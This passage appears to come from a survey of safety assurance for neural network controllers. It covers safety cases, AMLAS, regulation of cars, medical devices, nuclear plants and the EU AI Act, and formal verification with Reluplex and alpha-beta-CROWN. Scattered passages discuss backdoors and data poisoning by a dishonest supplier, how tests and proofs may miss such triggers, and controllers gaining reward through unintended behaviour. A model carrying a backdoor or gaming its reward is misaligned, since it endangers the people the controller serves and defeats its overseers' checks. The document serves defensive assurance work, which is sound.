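*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and describes the current handling of defeaters as largely ad hoc, with poor records of the doubts people raised and how they resolved them. One of its examples is the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. The paper proposes a standard card for each defeater, recording who raised it, where it applies and what risk remains after engineers have dealt with it. A later reviewer could then reopen the doubt if, for example, the operator wanted to fly the drone higher.

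### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at York also developed a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a template for the matching part of the argument.

In the first stage of AMLAS, scoping, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet. A car's vision component might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. If another sensor or an attentive driver would catch some of its mistakes, the engineers can require less of the component. In AMLAS, they take the system's safety requirements as given and justify them in the wider safety case.

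Next, the engineers turn the requirement into something they can measure. For the crossing, every box the network draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the person.

The third stage is data management, where the team checks that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Complete coverage quickly becomes unattainable as the number of conditions grows. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The team should know which combinations have no data and explain why those gaps are acceptable.

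The team then trains and tests candidate models (stage four), verifies the chosen one (stage five) and integrates it into the system (stage six). A failure at any point can send the team back to an earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a 2022 safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

In stage five, the people who collect the verification data look for realistic situations in which the model fails, such as a car approaching on the wrong side of an icy road in fog. They hide this data from the developers, who might otherwise train the model to pass those particular examples. This also gives some protection against a dishonest developer, but the tests may miss a backdoor because its trigger need not be realistic.

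### AMLAS-RL and a delivery vehicle

AMLAS mainly covers networks that learn offline from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They argue that engineers usually can't say whether a single command in a single state is safe, so requirements have to cover whole sequences of behaviour. When a network fully controls a vehicle, the network and the vehicle have the same requirements.

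The largest change is in data management. A reinforcement learning team has no fixed dataset to inspect, because the controller generates its own training data. The team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, and independent verifiers keep the verification plan from the developers. The four data properties apply to the simulator and the way training explores it. For example, an accurate simulator reproduces the real dynamics, and a complete one covers the operating environment. The developers also record the reward function, because a controller may get a high reward by behaving in unintended ways. When the finished system fails in integration tests, engineers log the sequence of states that led to the failure as well as the final command.

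Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in zones that could damage its cargo. A network reads 48 range measurements and sets the speed of each wheel. After training, the developers ran 1,000 trials with everything placed at random. The verifiers ran 500 more, then 250 that started close to the obstacle. They used another 5,000 trials to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, and calculated results from the model.

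| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verifiers' random tests | Starts near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | no more than 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions that end in a collision | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

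The vehicle met its targets everywhere except in the trials near the obstacle, where it missed two of the three. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should return to the data management stage and reconsider its plans. The hidden verification plan exposed a weakness that averaging over random trials had obscured.

The results that passed are also open to challenge. The vehicle must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, but an average of 15.94 allows many individual missions to exceed 20. A success rate of 60.2 percent in 1,000 trials barely clears the 60 percent target, and Hoeffding's inequality, applied earlier to the braking network, gives 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is at least about 56 percent. The formulas for the probabilistic model also contain a mistake. The definitions use 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the formulas swap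 the two, so read literally they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60 percent of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the mistake probably affects only the write-up. In a real safety case, someone would still have to check, because a computer can verify a formula that states the wrong requirement.

### Confirmation bias

The delivery vehicle's developers wanted it to pass, as people who write safety cases nearly always do. Critics argue that this makes safety cases prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The most prominent critic is the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She begins *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) by observing that certification regimes differ greatly in how they decide that a risk is acceptable and in what evidence they require. According to Hawkins,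 her main objections are that authors set out to confirm that a system is safe, that they often write the case after the design is finished, and that writing it can become mere paperwork.

Both sides of the debate over safety cases cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says the accident report found that the use of safety cases had contributed to the accident and created a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins quotes the same report's finding that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. The Nimrod safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers, yet people treated it as assurance. The two readings are compatible because a careful case might have prevented the accident, while the flawed one may have stopped people from looking further.

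Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They reject the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and reports research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Others doubt that safety cases are any worse than the alternatives. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the engineers who examine civil aircraft for the regulator don't suffer from the same bias "in spades". A message in another thread on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, describes companies that submit the same case for the same equipment under both regimes, and its author sees no systematic bias among assessors.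 These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements, and both regimes could still be biased, since an aviation examiner also works from the applicant's evidence.

The usual remedy is to make someone responsible for attacking the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes external review as a good defence, but says it typically happens only occasionally and mostly late. It recommends that engineers search for defeaters throughout development and document what they find. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) considers vigorous, sceptical debate the best protection. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models, accepts that developers will argue for the conclusion they want and balances their work with a "negative case" made of defeaters.

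That search can also be biased. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search depends on the reviewers' varying expertise and may become superficial. A reviewer who has never heard of backdoors, for example, is unlikely to list one. The quality of the search therefore depends heavily on who reviews the case and what the rules require them to consider.

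### Cars

Car makers can follow two voluntary documents. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, including vehicles, appeared in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. A developer who follows it writes a safety case, checks it against long lists of topics and known pitfalls, and has independent people assess it. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so the developer has to choose and defend a threshold. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends the industry's existing safety standards to data, training and monitoring, and also requires an assurance argument. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must later turn into a full standard or withdraw.

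EU law requires type approval, which means a national authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can put it on the market. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. The manufacturer must show that the system will be no riskier than manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The authority inspects the hazard analysis, has the vehicle tested on a track and in traffic, and simulates faults to see how it reacts.

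The authority reviews the argument itself less thoroughly. It makes "spot checks" that the reasoning is understandable, logical and implemented in the vehicle, and checks that the test plans are robust and complete. A clear argument based on one-sided evidence could pass the spot checks, so the authority's own tests have to catch problems the manufacturer avoided looking for.

The EU's small-series scheme also limits manufacturers to registering 1,500 of these vehicles per type per year, according to the recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 rules and lifted the limit for automated valet parking from 24 March 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains.

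A wider set of rules is close to taking effect. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and must monitor their vehicles after release, and the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation.

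The forum adopted the same technical content in two legal forms. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and that each accepts the others' approvals. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is only a template for countries such as the United States and China. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but under a United Nations treaty notice (2026), draft Regulation 185 will take effect six months after governments were notified on 30 July 2026, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a November 2026 document on interpreting the rules, which covers the structure of the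 safety case.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. The US road safety regulator began updating its voluntary guidance on 31 July 2026 and will take comments for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An American developer can therefore use a neural network to drive a car without submitting a safety case to a federal regulator, although states may impose conditions.

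### Medical devices

In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of infusion pumps present their evidence as a safety assurance case, much as Hawkins does. The FDA's most distinctive rules for AI, however, concern what happens after approval.

A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a neural network can easily be such a change. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The agency's final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software, issued in December 2024, recommends that manufacturers describe their intended changes, explain how they will carry out and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer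 may make those changes without another submission. The guidance is not binding, but the authorised plan is part of the terms on which the device may be sold, and changes outside it may need a new submission.

For the insulin network, a plan might allow yearly retraining on readings from an improved glucose sensor, as long as dangerously low blood sugar does not become more common in a fixed set of tests. Extending the pump from adults to children would change its intended use, so it would probably fall outside the plan.

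Since 2023, US law has required makers of connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for handling security vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The list can show that a neural network came from an outside supplier, but not what the supplier trained it to do. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 also names data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, as a threat to AI-enabled devices.

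### Nuclear plants

British nuclear operators must produce safety cases as a condition of their site licences, while American operators must meet more detailed regulations and the terms of each licence. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles but creates no new requirements.

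The regulators advise developers to consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and what its failure could cause. Under this approach, a program that sorts maintenance reports would need far less assurance than one that moves control rods. The regulators also acknowledge that engineers have no well-established way to estimate how often an AI component will fail. This is a serious gap because nuclear safety analyses combine the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and power supplies. They advise designing the surrounding system so that the plant stays safe when the AI is wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed in October 2024 with a commissioned study of gaps in its existing guidance on the use of AI.

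Nuclear security law is unusually direct about insiders. US plants must protect against a defined set of threats that includes cyber attacks and help from an insider. But the rule was written with plant staff in mind, and a data scientist who trains a controller at a software company years before delivery may never enter the plant.

### Industrial control

Many factories and waterworks can install a new controller without asking a safety regulator to approve it first. Their main AI guidance comes from security agencies. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that monitor and control physical processes.

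The agencies advise owners to learn how AI can fail, use it only where its benefits justify the risk, set up governance and testing, and keep people and fail-safe mechanisms able to intervene. They are especially wary of letting large language models make safety decisions. They also advise owners to ask vendors where AI is used in their products and how they built it, and to write security expectations into contracts. This advice is voluntary, and a small water company may lack both the expertise to assess vendors' answers and the bargaining power to insist on them.

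### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act affects all these sectors. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices were among these products when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. A separate high-risk category covers safety components used to run road traffic and to supply electricity, gas, heating and water. The Act covers cars and aircraft only indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules, as EASA is doing for aviation.

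The Act's definition of a safety component includes any part whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover most neural network controllers. For infrastructure, though, the preamble describes safety components as systems that protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. A network that shuts a valve when pressure rises too high would fit this description. The owner of a network that operates the valve continuously could argue that the network doesn't fit, even though its failure may be just as dangerous.

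Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness may involve backup or fail-safe plans. Under the cybersecurity paragraph, providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training). Few other safety rules name these dangers so plainly. But the paragraph describes the attackers as "unauthorised third parties", which fits an intruder better than a supplier's own engineer, who is authorised to alter the model.

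These obligations do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the separately listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The sectors compared

| Rules | Who judges the evidence | Whether the model may change after approval | Whether they consider a malicious supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, EU | National authority | Yes, but changes that affect the approval need review | Partly, through rules on tampering and cybersecurity |
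| Medical devices, US | FDA | Yes, within an authorised plan | Partly, through component lists and draft advice on data poisoning |
| Nuclear plants | Operator, then national regulator | Yes, under strict change control | Insiders and cyber attack, but not model suppliers specifically |
| Industrial control guidance | Owner | Owner decides | Yes, as questions and contract terms for vendors |
| EU AI Act | Outside body for regulated products, provider for infrastructure | Yes, if the provider planned the change before the first assessment | Poisoned data and pre-trained components |

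Systems that could do more harm don't always get a more independent assessment. An outside body will assess the insulin pump, which can harm one patient at a time, but under the AI Act the provider of a safety component for a city's water supply may assess it internally. Given the concerns about confirmation bias, someone hired to challenge the assessment would be most useful when it is internal, but the Act doesn't require this.

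Rules on changing a controller create a more awkward conflict between safety and security. A controller that never changes will keep its known faults and may perform worse as sensors age or patients differ from those in the training data. But each retraining gives a dishonest supplier another chance to insert a backdoor. A change plan approved in advance may even help such a supplier, who then knows which tests the new model must pass. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by having independent people withhold some of the tests from the supplier, as in AMLAS. EU authorities also require manufacturers to document how a vehicle processes data if it uses continuous learning, so investigators could at least find out what the system learned from.

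The provisions on suppliers mostly concern access and origin. UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, for example, requires manufacturers to show how they manage risks from their suppliers. An assessor can check contracts, access logs and component lists, but these have the same limits as aviation's development records when the harm is already in the model. Article 15 of the EU AI Act lets the provider decide how to detect a poisoned model.

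## Mathematical proofs about the network alone

Unlike records, audits and safety cases, a mathematical proof can establish what a finished network does on inputs that nobody tried. One proof can cover a whole region of inputs, including those that only an attacker would choose. Researchers call this work formal verification and the programs that search for the proofs verifiers.

A verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. For the braking network, the region might be every state with a distance of 27 to 30 metres and a speed of 19 to 20 metres per second, and the condition a deceleration of more than 7.5 metres per second squared. Li and colleagues write such properties as F(x) > 0 for all x in B, where B is a box that sets a minimum and maximum for each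 input. In the braking example, F(d, v) = π(d, v) − 7.5.

A proof covers every state in this box, including those a million tests would miss, so it would rule out even the one bad combination in a billion that an attacker could exploit.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property an engineer gives it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the developers of the verifier PyRAT claim it is sound and complete for the most common type of network.

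Soundness matters more for safety than completeness, because an unsound verifier may report that an unsafe controller is safe. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a safe controller, which wastes engineers' time.

A verifier can show that a property is false by giving a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A claimed proof has no such simple check, so a mistake in the verifier is much harder to notice.

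### Searching through the cases

Neurons in most of the networks that researchers verify apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then quickly determine whether any input breaks the condition.

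*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that a satisfiability solver's search grows exponentially because each ReLU neuron can be either active or inactive. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of these states, or up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Exact methods are designed to search these cases without listing them all. Satisfiability solvers describe the network and a violation of the property as one set of constraints, assign states to some neurons, and backtrack when those states contradict each other. Mixed-integer methods give each neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. If no combination satisfies all the constraints, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

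General-purpose solvers performed poorly on even simple questions about neural networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave five of these solvers up to four hours for each of eight such questions about aircraft networks. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the best answered three. The team's own program, Reluplex, answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

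Reluplex delays splitting a neuron into its active and inactive cases. It starts with trial values for the whole network, some of which may break the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. Meanwhile, it narrows the range of values that each neuron can take, and a neuron whose input can only be positive, or only negative, needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

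### Bounding and splitting

Other verifiers calculate limits on the output instead of searching for exact values. Consider a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of each quantity in the network from the ranges of its inputs. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The method treats the two neurons as independent, although the first can reach 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

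Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ > x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. Otherwise, the first neuron outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁. Both differences lie between 0 and 1, and the two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

A verifier can also split the input box, for example by cutting the range of x₁ at 0.5. In each smaller box, interval bounds limit one neuron to 0.5 and the other to 1, so y is at most 1.5, which is just enough. Halving the range of x₂ as well lowers the limit on y to 1. Calculating bounds and splitting wherever they are too loose is called branch and bound.

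Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, starts with better bounds. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example, z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. The first neuron is therefore at most (z + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − z)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, z cancels out and y is at most 1, without splitting. Linear bounds are tighter than intervals because they preserve the relationship between neurons that depend on the same inputs. Calculating the bounds takes about as long as calculating a gradient, the basic step in training a network.

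In larger networks, the straight lines leave a little slack at each undecided neuron, and the slack adds up over the layers. Alpha-beta-CROWN therefore usually works in three stages:

1. It searches for a counterexample by following the gradient towards worse outputs.
2. If it finds none, it calculates linear bounds over the whole region.
3. If these are inconclusive, it splits the region into smaller boxes, discards each box whose bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again.

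A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The verifier often cuts the input that contributes most to the uncertainty in the bound, which usually takes less work than always cutting the widest input. Users set a time limit, and a verifier that is complete in theory will return "unknown" if it runs out of time.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied together compress the ACAS Xu lookup tables from more than 2 gigabytes to less than 3 megabytes. The system's designers first tried a single network, then replaced it with 45 smaller ones to make each lookup faster. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU neurons and takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs.

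Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could rule out faults in the networks between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead used Reluplex to check ten properties.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time for completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
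| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10 | The advice is consistent within a particular region | 1 for each | Proved | 83 hours |
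| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |
| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The completed runs took about ten days in total. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault, because the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already found the same discrepancy, and the team planned to correct it by retraining. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep doing so when the intruder is far away.

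These were important results for 2017, but they concern single advisories. Katz and colleagues did not verify that an aircraft following the advisories would avoid a collision, and left that to later work.

### What verifiers can do now

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026. The main track contained 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. Alpha-beta-CROWN won, as it had the year before, solving 3,164 problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

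The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test for verifiers. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems, and allows 116 seconds per problem. Three tools solved them all, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. Based on the order of the published results, PyRAT proved property 1 on each network in under three seconds, not counting start-up time. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours on each network where it succeeded. Some of this improvement comes from faster hardware, but verifiers have also become much better. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is false, and alpha-beta-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds.

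Verifiers are software and have bugs too. The organisers marked at least one answer incorrect for eight of the 13 tools in the main track. One tool had 955 incorrect answers, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Even alpha-beta-CROWN had one, on a set of problems designed to expose unsound verifiers. An engineer who relies on a proof should therefore confirm it with a second tool.

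However, tools do not always confirm each other's proofs. On 200 problems involving small image-recognition networks called vision transformers, one tool reported 200 proofs and alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. The problem setters had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the organisers had little chance of catching a false proof. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to produce their proofs so that others can check them.

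### Why small controllers are easier

In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the number of cases to check. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method can always do it quickly. They showed how to turn any instance of a standard logic problem into a network, so that verifying the network also solves that instance. Real networks are usually much easier to verify than these, but an engineer can't know in advance how long a particular proof will take.

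The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that are split. Halving the range of each of five inputs creates 32 boxes. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range would create more than 10⁹²⁴ boxes. Verifiers therefore tend to split neurons instead of inputs when they analyse images, but image networks also have far more neurons.

Proofs also take longer when they cover a larger region of inputs. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to the inputs of one ACAS Xu network could alter its advisory. Around one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to rule this out for changes of up to 0.01 in each input, but about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

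Controllers that read a few measurements benefit on all these counts, but camera-driven controllers do not, as the competition's image problems show. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 160 of 200 problems on networks that sort such small images into 100 classes, with 100 seconds allowed for each problem. On networks trained to be easier to verify, it solved only 38 of 60 problems, which were chosen to include difficult ones. One of those networks classified 57 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but Alpha-beta-CROWN could prove for only 35 percent of the test images that the answer was correct and would stay correct under small changes to every pixel.

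Whether a property can be proved depends on more than the network's size. Alpha-beta-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change.

Researchers can sometimes reduce a camera problem to a few inputs. In one set of competition problems, a controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The researchers placed a second network in front of the controller to generate a runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce other images.

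### The specification problem

A proof shows only that the network satisfies the property as written. Properties 3 and 4 forbid "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, but a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy both, even if it turned into the other aircraft's path. Property 2, by contrast, was too strict and ruled out behaviour that the engineers later accepted.

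The choice of networks can matter just as much. Katz and colleagues checked properties 3 and 4 on 42 of the 45 networks and proved both properties for all 42. The competition checks them on all 45, and its results show that three networks violate each property. There may have been good reasons to leave those three out, but a reader who knew only that every attempted proof had succeeded could easily assume that the properties held for the whole system.

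It can also be difficult to translate a safety goal into a property that a verifier accepts. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood becomes too high. The network outputs a dose, so a verifier that sees only the network cannot check the concentration directly. The team had to calculate how much a dose raises the concentration at its peak. If c is the present concentration, f(c) the dose and K the peak rise per unit of dose, the property is

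c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe, for every c up to C_safe

where C_safe is the highest safe concentration. A network that never gave any antibiotic would satisfy this perfectly, although the patient might die of the infection. The property addresses only overdoses, so engineers would need another one to require enough treatment.

The published derivation also contains a mistake. The verification tool cannot represent some of the numbers in K exactly, so Sirman and colleagues replace them with approximations that should overstate the concentration. Their paper swaps the two cases that determine which way to round, so following it literally would understate the concentration instead. With close approximations the difference would be tiny, and the team's code may be correct. But a verifier would not detect this mistake, because it checks only the inequality it is given.

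Newer tools accept a wider range of properties, though engineers still have to decide which ones to require. The competition's 2026 format can express nonlinear conditions and relationships between several networks, which the earlier format could not.

This creates a large security difference between simple and camera-driven controllers. If the braking network reads only distance and speed, engineers can require strong braking in every state where the car is close to the obstacle. A proof that the network meets this requirement would rule out any backdoor that stops the car from braking in those states, whatever distance and speed the attacker chose as the trigger.

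If the network also reads a camera image, nobody has a formula for "every image that shows an obstacle". Engineers can instead take a set of recorded images and prove that small changes to their pixels do not alter the braking command. A mark painted on the obstacle changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the proofs do not cover the resulting image. Even if the proofs succeed for every recorded image, the network could still fail to brake when the mark appears.

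## Mathematical proofs about the controller and the machine together

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. The aircraft could still collide in many ways. For example, turning left and turning right are both sensible responses to an aircraft ahead, but an aircraft that keeps switching between them flies more or less straight on, even though every advisory satisfies the property.

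The command that causes an accident may also come long before it, as with the car that started braking half a second too late. A proof about trajectories therefore has to include the plant, to account for how each command changes its state. The two main methods are to calculate all the states that the closed loop can reach, or to look for a certificate, a function whose value shows that the system can never enter an unsafe state.

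### Calculating the reachable states

The reachable set contains all the states that the closed loop can enter from given starting states. Verifiers can rarely calculate this set exactly, so they calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set never overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe. If they overlap, the system may be unsafe, or the calculation may have been too coarse.

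Suppose the braking car starts between 60 and 62 metres from the obstacle, at 19.5 to 20.5 metres per second. A network verifier has shown that the network brakes at between 4 and 6 metres per second squared in all these states, and the car holds each command for half a second. The car slows noticeably in that time, so the calculation uses the exact formulas for constant deceleration:

v′ = v − aΔt

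d′ = d − vΔt + ½aΔt²

The lowest possible speed after one step is 19.5 − 6 × 0.5 = 16.5 metres per second, and the highest is 20.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 18.5. The shortest distance comes from the closest, fastest car with the weakest braking: 60 − 10.25 + 0.5 = 50.25 metres. The longest is 62 − 9.75 + 0.75 = 53 metres. These ranges form a new box, from which the verifier calculates the next step. If the network's braking stays between 4 and 6, the first two seconds look like this:

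| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 to 20.5 | 60 to 62 |
| 0.5 | 16.5 to 18.5 | 50.25 to 53 |
| 1.0 | 13.5 to 16.5 | 41.5 to 45.5 |
| 1.5 | 10.5 to 14.5 | 33.75 to 39.5 |
| 2.0 | 7.5 to 12.5 | 27 to 35 |

The range of speeds is now five times as wide as at the start, and the range of distances four times. The real spread may be much smaller. Suppose that in the first step the network brakes harder when the car is faster, with a = 2v − 35, which gives exactly 4 at the lowest speed and 6 at the highest. After half a second the speed is v − ½(2v − 35) = 17.5 metres per second, whatever it was before. The real spread in speed is now zero, but the spread in the box has doubled, because the calculation kept the range of braking without recording which braking goes with which speed. Interval bounds on a network alone have the same weakness, but here each step also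 starts from the inflated result of the step before.

The box is still tight enough to prove this car safe. In the worst case it allows, the car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared from 20.5 metres per second and needs about 52.5 of the 60 metres available to stop. If the car started 10 metres closer, the box would reach the obstacle and the verifier would have to return "unknown", even if the real network always stopped the car in time.

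Engineers can reduce the excess by dividing the starting states into smaller boxes and analysing each one. They can also replace the boxes with shapes that preserve the relationship between distance and speed. The tool CROWN-Reach, for example, combines alpha-beta-CROWN's linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the plant's motion.

### What the tools can prove

Researchers compare such tools every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed in the latest edition on 12 systems with neural network controllers. In one system, which is similar to the braking example, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that it does, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

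The two largest systems each have 12 numbers in their state. One is a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, which must climb to within 6 centimetres of its target altitude within five seconds. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove this. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove it only after shrinking the range of each of the six starting positions and speeds to a hundredth of its original size, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume of starting states. The other system is a simplified aeroplane, and three tools took no more than seven seconds to show that its controller breaks the requirement.

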